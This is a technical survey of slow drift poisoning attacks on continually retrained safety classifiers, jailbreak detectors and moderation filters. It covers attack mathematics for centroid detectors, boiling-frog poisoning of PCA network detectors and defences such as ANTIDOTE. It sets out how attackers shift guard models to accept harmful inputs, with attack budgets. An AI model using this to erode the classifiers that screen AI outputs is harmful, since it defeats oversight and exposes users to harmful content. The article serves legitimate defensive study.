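# Slow drift attacks on continually retrained safety classifiers and moderation filters

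## What retrained safety classifiers are and what a slow drift attack is

A safety classifier is a model that labels an input or an output as acceptable or harmful. Spam filters classify email, moderation filters classify the posts and videos on a platform, and jailbreak detectors look for prompts meant to get a language model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. A guard model is a safety classifier that screens a language model's prompts, its answers or both. Operators retrain these classifiers regularly because what people send keeps changing, and some of the new training data comes from the people the classifiers are meant to stop. In a slow drift attack, an attacker exploits this by getting chosen examples or labels into many successive rounds of retraining, each contribution too small to stand out, until the classifier accepts harmful inputs that it used to block.

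### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers produce a score before they produce a verdict. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model receives a piece of content and a policy and estimates the probability that the content violates the policy. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. With a threshold of 0.8, a spam filter sends an email that scores 0.81 to the spam folder and delivers one that scores 0.79. An attacker can therefore get a scam through by lowering its score to slightly below the threshold, even if it still looks suspicious.

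A harmful input that gets through is a false negative, and a harmless input that the filter blocks is a false positive. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier catches. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) used a malware detector that counts how many groups of detection rules a file sets off. They required more than six before the rules alone could label a file as malware, because false positives were their chief concern, and they accepted that a high threshold risks missing some malware.

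Even a low false positive rate can block many harmless prompts, because harmless prompts far outnumber jailbreaks. Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts a day, of which a thousand are jailbreaks. A detector that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts blocks about ten thousand of them, or ten for every jailbreak. At 0.1%, it blocks about a thousand. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how many jailbreaks a detector catches at false positive rates as low as 0.1%.

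The harm from a false negative depends on what got through, which could be an unwanted advertisement or usable help with a weapon. False positives do steadier harm, through lost mail, refused questions and videos that lose their audience. Operators also hear more about false positives, because a user whose harmless request the filter blocked will complain, while a user whose jailbreak worked keeps quiet. The complaints therefore give operators a reason to make the classifier accept more, which is also what the attacker wants.

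### Why a frozen classifier goes stale

Many learning methods assume that the data a model will work on come from the same distribution as its training data, an assumption that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call stationarity in *The security of machine learning*. For a safety classifier, this holds at best on the day of release. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on one month of prompts from 2023 and did not retrain it. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Saul and colleagues found similar decay in a frozen malware classifier. On files from 2019 and 2020, its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.975 to 0.91 in a year. Both datasets are old, and the decay may well be faster now, since language models let an abuser produce large numbers of new variants with little effort.

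The general name for such change is concept drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines it formally. At time t, an input X and its correct label y come from a joint distribution p_t(X, y), and drift has occurred between two moments if this distribution differs between them. Virtual drift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(X), while real drift is a change in the correct label for a given input, p(y|X).

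Spam changes in both ways. According to *"In vivo" spam filtering*, some topics, such as mortgage refinancing, persist while others arrive in epidemics, and word frequencies change even within the persistent topics. These are changes in the inputs. The correct label for the same message can also change, because people revise their opinion of what counts as spam, as *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) observes. On moderated platforms, labels change when the platform revises its guidelines. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* that TikTok's annotation guidelines change frequently, often every month.

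For jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues used archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreak prompts and voted on them. Over 2023, one prompt after another became popular and displaced earlier ones. The researchers assumed that a prompt's correct label stays fixed, so their frozen detector got worse entirely because the inputs changed. This kind of change is called "virtual" drift, and it can let through more than twenty times as many attacks.

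Drift can also be sudden, gradual or recurring. In sudden drift, one distribution replaces another all at once. In gradual drift, the two coexist for a while as the new one takes over. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, model gradual drift with a probability that rises linearly. If the change runs from item t₁ to item t₂ of the stream, then item j comes from the new distribution with probability (j − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁). In recurring drift, an old concept returns after an absence, like the spam campaigns in *Incremental personalized E-mail spam filter using novel TFDCR feature selection* (2019) that disappear and later reappear.

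Incremental drift, which some researchers treat as a type of gradual drift, matters most here because slow drift attacks imitate it. The old concept turns into the new one through a series of intermediate concepts with no clear boundary. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that the intermediate steps may not be statistically significant.

### The update cycle

Retraining is the usual remedy for drift. In each update cycle, developers collect inputs, label them, retrain the classifier, test it and release the next version. An outsider has some influence at every stage.

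Operators collect retraining data from traffic, to which anyone with an account can contribute. Some systems learn mainly from what the current version accepted, so an attacker can influence training just by submitting content that version accepts. Others learn from attacks that the operator has captured. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak detector whose human reviewers keep adding new malicious and benign prompts to the knowledge base it consults. Attackers can influence this kind of data too, because they write the attacks that are captured. Barreno and colleagues recount a case from 2006, the "red herring" attack on a system that learned virus signatures. The attacker put irrelevant features into every malicious sample that the defender collected. The system treated those features as essential, so it failed to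 detect later samples without them.

People or an automated system must then label the collected content. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes the traditional arrangement, in which human experts apply written guidelines and the model learns from their decisions. An attacker can still choose the content but has little control over the label. User reports give attackers some control over labels. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes groups of spammers reporting masses of spam to Gmail as "not spam".

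Attackers can also influence labels made by machines. At TikTok, a large offline model labels about 200,000 videos a day, and its labels help train the much smaller models that moderate the live platform. For issues with clear guidelines, such as clickbait, the system accepts a label if the large model is confident and otherwise sends the video to a human reviewer. For harder issues, such as sexually suggestive content, a human always labels the video as well. Staff check a sample of the automatically accepted labels, and corrections from successful appeals are added to the training data. Despite these checks, whoever makes a video can influence how confident the large model is, and so whether a reviewer sees the video. Adding a second machine labeller would not help much because, as Chen and colleagues found, it tends to give the same answer as the first.

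The cheapest method is self-labelling, in which the current classifier or another model labels the data for the next version. When a classifier labels its own data, an attack it misses enters the next training set labelled as harmless.

An attacker's influence on retraining depends partly on the attacker's share, written ν, which is the fraction of new training data the attacker controls. For example, an attacker who controls 500 of 100,000 new items has ν = 0.005. Influence also depends on how much old data the operator keeps. A classifier that trains only on a sliding window of recent items adapts quickly, but the honest examples that contradict the attacker eventually drop out of the window, and a patient attacker can wait for that.

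Operators test a retrained classifier before release, but the test protects them only if the attacker can't influence its examples. If the test examples come from the same recent traffic and labelling process as the training data, the attacker has influenced both. A test that never changes also becomes outdated, as a classifier does. To address this, the measurement system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) runs periodic checks against refreshed sets of trusted labels to detect changes in policy, content or the model, though every refresh lets in new material from outside.

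Once released, the new version decides which inputs get through and, in many systems, which ones reach a reviewer. Those decisions shape the training data for the next version, which lets an attacker's small pushes accumulate. The attacker can also check whether the last push worked by submitting an input and seeing how the system handles it.

The cycle can continue even without retraining. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that decides each new item by a vote among similar past cases from a library. The model that measures similarity stays frozen, but the library keeps growing from live moderation logs, after moderators audit a sample of the candidates. An outsider who cannot change the model may still get a case into the library.

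### Where the slow drift attack belongs

Barreno and colleagues sort attacks on learning systems along three axes. A causative attack influences the training data, while an exploratory attack probes the trained model for mistakes without changing it. An integrity attack aims to cause false negatives, so that harm gets in, while an availability attack aims to cause false positives, so that the filter blocks legitimate use, such as a competitor's mail. An attack may also be targeted at one input or indiscriminate over a broad class. The axes are independent, so they give eight classes of attack.

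In their example of a causative integrity attack, a spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" but first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The earlier message is harmless advice, but a filter that only counts single words cannot distinguish it from the pitch. If the filter trains on the earlier message as legitimate mail, the pitch is more likely to get through.

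A slow drift attack is a causative integrity attack, targeted or indiscriminate, that extends over many updates. *BEBP* (2018), a paper on intrusion detection, calls its version "chronic poisoning" and likens it to an earlier "boil frog" attack. Both alter the training data at each update of the model. An attacker could also gradually make a filter block more harmless material, but that would be an availability attack, which the term does not cover. Barreno and colleagues mostly analyse their attacks as games played once. They also mention a repeated game, in which both sides know everything that happened in earlier rounds and care about the total cost, and this models a slow drift attack better.

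Evasion is the most closely related attack. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it as modifying inputs at deployment so that the model misclassifies them, without changing the model itself. Evasion can also produce drift. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes attackers who probe a deployed classifier and then move their malicious inputs to wherever it is weak, so hostile drift in the traffic does not prove that anyone is poisoning the training data. Under self-labelling, however, every successful evasion becomes a training example with the wrong label, and the evader poisons the classifier without trying to. Piet and colleagues found that weekly self-labelled retraining worked well on their prompts, which they credit to how slowly jailbreaks changed. But they assumed an attacker who is unaware of the detector or does not adapt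 to it, whereas slow drift attackers do adapt and deliberately change their inputs slowly.

One-off poisoning tries to shift the classifier in a single update. A large shift usually requires a large or extreme batch of data, and an operator who compares the new version with the previous one has a fair chance of noticing the change. This comparison is much less effective against a slow drift attack, because earlier poisoned updates have already shifted the previous version.

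In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to a harmful input, which the model then misjudges. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. A slow drift attack needs no such pattern. It shifts the classifier's decision boundary so that the classifier accepts a whole region of harmful inputs, including inputs from people who had no part in the attack.

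### The defender's dilemma

Barreno (2008) notes in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* that machine learning is useful because it adapts to changing conditions, but "attackers can influence those conditions to mislead the learner." A classifier becomes outdated within months if it never learns, but if it learns freely from new data, it also learns from whatever an attacker supplies. Rejecting all unfamiliar data doesn't solve the problem because, as Korycki and Krawczyk point out, a learner that treats every new distribution as corrupt cannot adapt to legitimate change.

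They hope to distinguish real drift from attacks by expecting real drift to become increasingly present as the stream goes on, and attacks to come periodically and make up a small part of the data. The assumption about size is plausible, but the one about timing only fits an impatient attacker. Judged by timing, someone who contributes a little to every update for a year will look much like real drift.

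If people carefully labelled everything, an attacker could still choose what content to submit but not how it was labelled. Chen and colleagues put the cost of manual annotation at tens of millions of dollars a month, and machine labels cut the human work by between 27% and 85%, depending on the issue. An operator who won't pay for full manual labelling has to train on cheaper signals, which are the easiest for outsiders to influence.

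## The mathematics of moving a detector that learns from accepted inputs

One simple kind of self-labelling can be analysed exactly. The detector accepts an input if it resembles past inputs, then adds it to the set it uses to judge the next one. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast an attacker can move such a detector and what stops the movement. They had network intrusions in mind, but most of the mathematics applies to any input that a program can turn into a list of numbers.

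*Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) reports that the problem came up during the design of virus and intrusion detectors, and that Nelson analysed it in 2005 and again with Joseph in 2006. Nelson and Joseph studied a detector that never discards old data, and found that the number of inputs an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the detector must be moved. Kloft and Laskov later found that a detector loses this protection if it discards old data. They also found that harmless traffic limits the attack in a different way.

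### Displacement and the attacker's best point

Each input is a point in a space where similar inputs lie close together. The detector calculates the centre c as the mean of its training points and accepts a new point x if x is within a radius r of c. It rejects points farther out and does not train on them. After each accepted point, it recalculates the mean. The radius stays fixed because operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and because a radius that adjusted itself would give attackers a second thing to poison.

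The attacker has a harmful input A that lies outside this sphere. The attacker cannot alter the stored data and can only send new points. Let a be an arrow of length 1 pointing from the original centre c₀ towards A. The displacement after i new points is

Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀)·a / r

The dot product keeps only the movement towards A, and dividing by r expresses it in radii. If A lies 1.2 radii from the original centre, a displacement of 0.2 moves the edge of the sphere to A, and the detector accepts A. Once the displacement exceeds 2, the new sphere no longer overlaps the old one, so the detector rejects everything it originally accepted.

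Suppose a new point x enters the mean with weight w. The centre moves to c + w(x − c), so the displacement grows by w(x − c)·a / r. This is largest when x lies in the direction of A and as far from c as possible. But the detector discards any point more than r from c, so the best choice is x = c + ra, on the edge of the sphere facing the target. This point adds w to the displacement.

The same geometry shows why an attacker would spread the work over many updates. All the points in one batch must lie inside the current sphere, so their mean does too, and a single update moves the centre by less than one radius, however large the batch. The total movement over many updates has no such limit, because each update also moves the sphere in which the next points must lie.

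### Why forgetting makes movement cheap

Take first a detector that starts with n points and remembers everything. The first attack point is one of n + 1, the second one of n + 2, and so on, so each has less weight than the one before. If the attacker always picks the best point, the displacement is

Dᵢ = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points to reach a displacement D. This is Nelson and Joseph's exponential result, for which Kloft and Laskov give a new proof. The attacker's own earlier points add to the difficulty because they stay in the mean and reduce how far each later point can move it.

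Now let the detector keep a fixed window of n points. In the version that is easiest to analyse, each new point replaces one nth of the current mean, so the new centre is c + (x − c)/n. Every attack point now has the same weight, 1/n, and

Dᵢ = i/n

The thousandth point moves the centre as far as the first did. For n = 1,000, and with the attacker supplying all the new data, the two formulas give these numbers:

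| Displacement needed | Attack points, fixed window | Attack points, full memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 58 | 60 |
| 0.179 | 179 | 196 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 19,086 |

With full memory, an attacker needs more than six times as many inputs to reach a displacement of 3. At small displacements, full memory makes almost no difference, because ln(1 + i/n) is close to i/n when i is much smaller than n. The two small values in the table are the distances of the nearest and farthest attacks in Kloft and Laskov's test on web requests. Full memory protects well against inputs that look nothing like ordinary traffic, but hardly at all against inputs just outside the accepted region. The latter are probably the greater worry for a safety classifier, since abusers already write their inputs to look ordinary.

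Few operators could use unlimited memory. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, call the assumption of unlimited memory unrealistic, because a detector that remembers everything responds less and less to legitimate change as well as to attacks. With a finite window, doubling its size n doubles the number of points the attacker must send, but the detector also takes twice as long to follow a real shift in what people write.

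An operator could also change which old point to drop. Dropping one at random gives the same displacement, i/n, on average, and dropping the oldest is about as easy to exploit. Dropping the stored point nearest to the new one should preserve the variety of the window, but it slows the attack only when the space has few dimensions. Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with 100 stored points and 500 attack points in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions. The centre still moved at a steady rate, which was about as slow as with full memory in few dimensions but faster than i/n in many. In a high-dimensional space a point's nearest neighbour can be far away, so replacing that neighbour with the new point moves the mean a long way. Representations of text usually have hundreds of dimensions or more, so this rule is unlikely to protect a text filter.

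### How harmless traffic pulls the centre back

An attacker who supplies every new point is an extreme case. Suppose instead that the attacker supplies a fraction ν of the new points and the rest are harmless, with their mean still at the original centre c₀. The window is again fixed at n points.

In an average update, the attacker's points push the centre forward by ν/n. The harmless points lie, on average, D radii behind the current centre, so they pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The expected displacement after the next point is therefore

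E(Dᵢ₊₁) = E(Dᵢ) + [ν − (1 − ν)E(Dᵢ)]/n

The push stays constant while the pull grows with distance. They balance when the displacement reaches ν/(1 − ν), and the expected displacement never exceeds this value. The exact result is

E(Dᵢ) = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i] · ν/(1 − ν)

where i now counts all new points, harmless ones included. With n = 1,000 and ν = 0.05, the ceiling is about 0.053. After 1,000 new points, 50 of them the attacker's, the expected displacement is 0.032. After 3,000 it is 0.050, and from then on the attacker gains almost nothing by continuing.

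The formula implies that an attacker must supply at least D/(1 + D) of all new data to reach a displacement of D, which is three quarters for a displacement of 3. Kloft and Laskov rightly consider this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one, because an attacker cannot overcome it by waiting longer. A detector with full memory has the same balance point but approaches it more slowly, because its shrinking weights reduce both the attacker's push and the pull of normal data.

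However, this limit holds only on average. The centre fluctuates when the window is small, so an attacker who needs the detector to accept a harmful input only once can wait until chance moves the centre far enough. Larger windows reduce these fluctuations, which is another reason to prefer them.

A more serious gap is that the calculation assumes the detector keeps accepting every harmless point. But as the sphere moves, harmless points on the far side fall outside it, the detector stops learning from them, and their pull on the centre disappears. The attacker's share of the accepted data rises, and the centre moves faster. Kloft and Laskov close this gap by capping the false positive rate at α. If the detector rejects more than a fraction α of harmless inputs, the attack has failed, and the operator reloads a safe state.

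Below the cap, the attacker still gains in two ways. Only a fraction of the harmless points, at least 1 − α, continues to pull. And since the missing ones tend to lie on the side away from the target, the remaining ones lean towards it, which adds at most α(1 − ν) to the push. The new ceiling is

E(D) ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

If α is zero, this reduces to ν/(1 − ν). With ν = 0.05 and a cap of 0.5%, the ceiling rises only from 0.053 to 0.058. With a cap of 10%, it would be 0.17, about three times the original. A strict cap is therefore useful, but enforcing it requires an accurate count of false positives. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate. The estimate also requires inputs the operator knows to be harmless, which are scarce in a self-labelling system.

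### The test on web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on traffic to the web server of Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days and drew 2,950 of them at random as harmless data. The harmful inputs were 69 attack instances from 20 exploits, generated with Metasploit, a toolkit for testing a system's defences. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contains, which gives almost 17 million possible dimensions. But about 250 directions captured 99% of the variation.

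In one experiment the attacker controlled all the new data. The detector had a window of 250 requests and a radius that rejected 0.1% of its harmless training data, and each newly accepted request replaced its nearest neighbour. To get the detector to accept an exploit, the researchers had to overwrite between 2% and 35% of the window, or roughly 5 to 88 requests, depending on the exploit. (In an earlier version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2010) give the range as 0 to 35%.) The centre moved at a constant rate, as the theory predicts, but about half as fast as i/n. The researchers attributed the slower movement to approximations, since a real request can only come close to the ideal point on the edge of the sphere.

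These numbers are small because the exploits started only 0.058 to 0.179 radii beyond the edge, with the centre calculated from 1,000 harmless requests. Each needed far less displacement than the 3 in the worked example.

The later experiments let harmless traffic continue during the attack. Kloft and Laskov used the distances to calculate a critical share for each exploit, below which the attack should fail however long it lasts. These shares ranged from 5.5% for the nearest exploit to 15.2% for the farthest. In simulations, the attack for the nearest exploit failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%, while the attack for the farthest failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The results matched the predictions closely even though the data did not strictly meet the theory's assumptions, but the simulations covered only these two exploits and redrew harmless requests from a fixed pool.

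Whether 5.5% is a lot depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov argue that sending so much traffic to a highly visible site would be exorbitantly expensive. But their own server received only about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker could reach a share of 5.5% there with some 840 extra requests a day, or 15.2% with about 2,600. One computer could send either number in minutes. The attacker's share also has to be measured against the training data rather than all traffic. A moderation filter may process millions of posts a day and still learn what is normal in a small language, or about an obscure topic, from a few hundred. An attacker who concentrates on that language or topic may supply a large share of those posts.

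### How well the assumptions hold

The weakest assumption is that harmless traffic has a fixed mean, since operators retrain a classifier because traffic changes. If the harmless mean shifts m radii towards the target, the balance point becomes m + ν/(1 − ν). A shift of 0.1 radii would raise the ceiling for an attacker with a 5% share from 0.053 to 0.153 radii, which would otherwise require a 13% share. An attacker can wait for harmless traffic to move in a convenient direction and add a little to that movement. Traffic that moves away from the target helps the defender, but the attacker can choose a target that suits the trend.

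Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the exact state of the model throughout. This overestimates most attackers, which is the safer error in a security analysis. They argue that someone who observes the same traffic can train nearly the same detector. That is plausible for an attacker who can watch a server's requests, but less so for one who sees only whether a platform removed a post.

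Later work suggests that attackers can do well with less knowledge. In a theoretical analysis from *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019), an attacker who observes the model performs near-optimally without fully knowing the data distribution. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic went further in *Biometric Backdoors* (2019), simulating attacks on face recognition systems that add each accepted picture to the user's stored template. The attackers had one picture of the victim and did not know the template. When they knew the neural network that processed the pictures, over 70% of attacks succeeded with fewer than ten attempts to insert a picture. Keeping the network secret, which forced them to work from a substitute, lowered the success rate to about 15%.

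A detector that uses a single sphere can cover a complicated region of real inputs if it has a kernel, a function that compares inputs as if they lay in a richer space. The ceiling for a given attacker's share still holds in that space. The attacker may fall short of it, because there may be no real input that corresponds to the ideal point. Researchers have also poisoned detectors that describe normal data by a flat subspace instead of a sphere, but the formulas above do not apply to those detectors.

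### From a sphere to a neural text classifier

The results carry over most directly to filters that use a frozen neural network only to turn text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. If the filter then compares each new text with the average of accepted texts, it is a centroid detector, and the formulas apply to its embeddings. The face recognition systems were of this type. Lovisotto and colleagues tested three neural networks, each combined with several simple classifiers, one of which measured the distance to a centroid. Each template began with ten pictures, so a single accepted picture had a lot of weight, as the theory predicts for a small n. Lovisotto and colleagues also expected that giving recent pictures more weight would speed up the attack, as forgetting does.

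The theory also suggests a weakness in the attack, because every ideal attack point lies in the same direction from the centre, whereas harmless inputs scatter. Lovisotto and colleagues built a detector that looks for this shared direction. It caught over 99% of attacks after two inserted pictures, but at the setting where missed attacks and false alarms are equally common, both rates were between 7% and 14%, depending on what made the legitimate pictures vary.

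The proof of the ceiling does not apply to a guard model whose developers retrain the network itself. Such a model has no centre or radius, and ordinary training has no equivalent of the r/n limit on how far one accepted point can move the mean. A few texts may change the verdict on many others that share some feature with them. However, such a classifier usually also trains on harmful examples, whereas the centroid detector discards the points it rejects. Those examples can hold the boundary in place, provided their labels are right and some of them lie near the region under attack.

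The idea of a balance between push and pull still applies. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) studies models that learn from a stream of small batches while an attacker alters the labels. Let d be the model's distance from the correct solution, where 0 is correct and 1 is the attacker's target. For a linear model with large batches, d settles at about 1/(1 + C/ρ), where ρ is the fraction of examples the attacker can alter and C is how heavily the attacker is penalized for large changes to the labels. Lowering ρ therefore has the same effect as raising C. As with the centroid, continuing the attack does not move the model past this point.

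The model's accuracy does not change in proportion to d. If the attacker wants every verdict reversed, a linear model trained on large batches gets every verdict right while d is below one half and every verdict wrong once d exceeds one half. Margiotta and colleagues found a similar collapse in neural networks that sorted handwritten digits or told cats from dogs. The change was less abrupt with smaller batches. An operator who watches only accuracy could therefore see little sign of an attack that has already covered almost half the distance.

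Smaller batches also helped the attacker, who could fit the altered labels more closely to the examples. At C = 1, with the attacker free to alter any label, the formula for the linear model gives d = 0.75 for batches of one example and 0.5 for very large batches. This is a reason to be careful with classifiers that update after every report or correction. The evidence is indirect, though, because the experiments used images, independent examples and no defences, and the researchers retrained only the last layer of the larger networks. The attacker also controlled labels directly, whereas many people who attack a moderation filter control only what they post.

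## Experiments with gradual poisoning of network and industrial detectors

In the best-known experiment on slow drift attacks, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009, *ANTIDOTE*) poisoned a detector that looks for attacks on a backbone network, the high-capacity links that carry traffic between regions. The detector has no centre or radius, but like the centroid detector it labels its own training data, because each week it learns from the traffic it accepted the week before. The researchers named their gradual attack "boiling frog", after the folk tale that a frog will let itself be boiled if the water heats slowly enough. About a decade later, researchers tried similar attacks on neural networks that monitor water treatment plants, and at first these networks seemed much harder to poison.

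### How the network detector works

The network was Abilene, which connected American universities and had 12 access points, giving 144 possible flows from one point to another. Every five minutes the detector receives the volume of traffic on each of 54 links, but not the volume of each flow. It has to detect from the link volumes when one flow suddenly grows. The usual example is a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a victim with traffic.

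Such a flood can be hard to see on a busy link, but normal traffic has a pattern that helps. Volumes on different links tend to rise and fall together, so a few combinations of links account for most of the variation. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, finds these combinations. On Abilene, four of them captured most of the variation across all 54 links, and the detector treats the flat space they span as normal. It splits each new measurement into a part that lies in this normal subspace and a residual that lies outside it. It raises an alarm if

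‖residual‖² > Q

where Q is a threshold calculated from the training data.

PCA is vulnerable because it measures only how much traffic varies, whatever the reason. An attacker who plans to flood a flow can first add uneven traffic, called chaff, to it while the detector is training. Traffic on that flow's links then varies more, and the normal subspace tilts towards those links. When the flood comes, more of it falls inside the subspace and less in the residual. Ignoring other traffic, the length of the residual is the size of the flood times the sine of the angle between the flood's direction and the subspace. If poisoning reduces that angle from 90° to 30°, the residual halves, and the attacker can send a flood twice as large without raising the residual above its original level.

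### One week of poisoning

Rubinstein and colleagues used Abilene traffic from 2004. They added chaff to one week, trained the detector on it, and tested the detector on the following week. They picked two weeks in which the unpoisoned detector missed unusually few attacks. For each of the 144 flows in each of the 2,016 five-minute intervals of the test week, they replaced the real volume with one large enough to count as an attack. They measured evasion by the false negative rate over all these cases, which was 3.67% without poisoning.

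The result depended on what the attacker knew. An attacker who could see only the current traffic at the entry point raised the false negative rate to 28%, using chaff that increased average traffic on the affected links by 10%. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised the rate to 38% with the same amount of chaff and to 90% with about 30% chaff. Rubinstein and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic and included this case to find the limits of the method. They also point out that an attacker with a 28% chance of success can try again, although each failure gives the operator an alarm to investigate.

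An earlier abstract by the same group, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), reports that 10% extra traffic raised the rate from 4% to 24%, and that only 4% extra traffic was enough to double the original rate. The difference between 24% and the later 28% is too small to matter here.

With 20% chaff, the poisoned detector's trade-off between detections and false alarms was close to that of random guessing at every threshold, so an operator could not have repaired the detector by choosing a different one. According to the 2008 abstract, adding more principal components did not help either.

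### The boiling frog schedule

In the gradual version, the attacker starts with little chaff and adds more every week. At the end of each week, the detector discards the intervals it flagged as anomalous and retrains from scratch on the rest. Rubinstein and colleagues tested four schedules, in which average traffic on the attacked links grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week.

At 5% a week, the false negative rate reached 50% after three weeks, matching the 2008 abstract. At 15% a week, it passed 70% in the same time. The slower schedules were harder to notice. At 1%, 2% and 5%, the detector discarded only about 5% of the chaff each week. At 15%, it discarded considerably more at first, but after about a month it let through as much chaff as on the slower schedules.

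The attacker needed to raise average traffic by about 18% to reach a false negative rate of 50% in a single week. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the boiling frog attack needs far less chaff, and a companion paper, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, likewise describes a large reduction in volume for a moderately longer attack. But the reduction looks smaller if the growth compounds, as their definition of the schedule implies. Traffic would then be 5% above its original level in the first week, 10% in the second and 16% in the third, which is almost the 18% that the sudden attack needed. Over the three weeks, the attacker would send chaff equal to about 31% of one week's normal traffic, more than the sudden attack used.

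This fits how the detector retrains. It starts from scratch every week, so chaff from the first week is no longer in the training data by the third. Earlier chaff helps the attacker only by changing the detector that selects the next training set. Going slowly therefore helps mainly because each week looks similar to the one before, and the detector accepts chaff it might otherwise have partly discarded.

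The comparison is also weakened by a difference in traffic. The one-week attacks used real traffic, but the boiling frog attacks used simulated traffic, which the researchers built from regular cycles, random noise and occasional anomalies fitted to one real week. They had to simulate it because the real traffic changed so much over six months that even the unpoisoned detector did not work reliably from one week to the next. They regard stable traffic as an easy case for the detector, so its failure there is a bad sign. But stable traffic also helps a slow attacker, because no natural changes disrupt the poisoning. The experiment therefore shows that slow poisoning can work on this kind of detector, but it is weaker evidence of how long the attack would take on a real network.

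### ANTIDOTE and the robust subspace

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, keeps the idea of a normal subspace but changes how the detector estimates it. Ordinary PCA looks for directions with high variance, and a few extreme values can raise the variance enormously. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation instead. For a set of values r, this is

MAD = 1.486 × median |rᵢ − median(r)|

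where the factor 1.486 makes it agree with the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.

For example, the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of 1.6 and a MAD of 1.5. If an attacker changes the 12 to 50, the standard deviation rises to 18.1, while the MAD does not change. ANTIDOTE uses an existing algorithm called PCA-GRID to search for the directions in which the MAD is largest. It also replaces the mean, from which PCA measures all deviations, with a multidimensional version of the median.

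ANTIDOTE also changes the rule for setting the alarm threshold. The original rule was based on a normal distribution of residuals, but large residuals were more common in the Abilene data than a normal distribution predicts. For the robust subspace, the old rule greatly underestimated the spread of the residuals, which would have set the threshold too low and caused false alarms. ANTIDOTE fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more large values, and again uses the median and the MAD so that a few poisoned intervals cannot distort the fit.

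In one demonstration, a fully informed attacker added 35% chaff. The main direction found by ordinary PCA shifted strongly towards the target flow, while ANTIDOTE's shifted noticeably less. In their tests, Rubinstein and colleagues found that ANTIDOTE made evasion harder, rejected more of the poisoned training data and protected nearly all flows. On clean data, its error rates did not differ significantly from those of ordinary PCA. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later book chapter from the group, adds that ANTIDOTE also had a significantly lower false positive rate under poisoning.

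A median gives only limited protection against a patient attacker. As long as fewer than half the measurements are poisoned, no attacker can move the median arbitrarily far. But small additions to most of the week's intervals would exceed that limit, even if the total volume were modest. The guarantee also doesn't prevent a small shift each week, and the next week's detector learns from whatever data this week's detector accepted. Robust estimation therefore works best against attackers who rely on a minority of unusual points, and slow drift attackers have good reason to avoid unusual points.

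### Neural detectors in water plants

The industrial experiments used autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal data reconstructs unfamiliar data less accurately, so the detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is large. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested whether an attacker could slowly teach such a detector to accept false sensor readings. Their data came from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant that researchers in Singapore built for security experiments.

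The attacker in these experiments controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector. In a typical attack, the attacker makes a full tank read as nearly empty, so the plant keeps filling it until it overflows. First, the attacker feeds in false readings that move step by step from normal values towards those planned for the final attack. The detector is retrained only on data that raise no alarm. Kravchik and Shabtai counted the poisoning as successful only if the final attack raised no alarm and the detector still raised none on normal data. This is stricter than Rubinstein and colleagues' measure, the share of attacks that go undetected.

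Kravchik and Shabtai could not hide any of the ten attacks they took from the SWaT data at full size. When they scaled the attacks down, four went undetected, one of them so small that it needed no poisoning. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of the four, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the other. In experiments with artificial signals, the larger attacks needed more poisoned data than there was clean training data. The amount of poisoned data needed grew roughly in line with the size of the training set, much as it does for a centroid detector with a fixed window. They concluded that these industrial detectors were more robust than image or malware classifiers.

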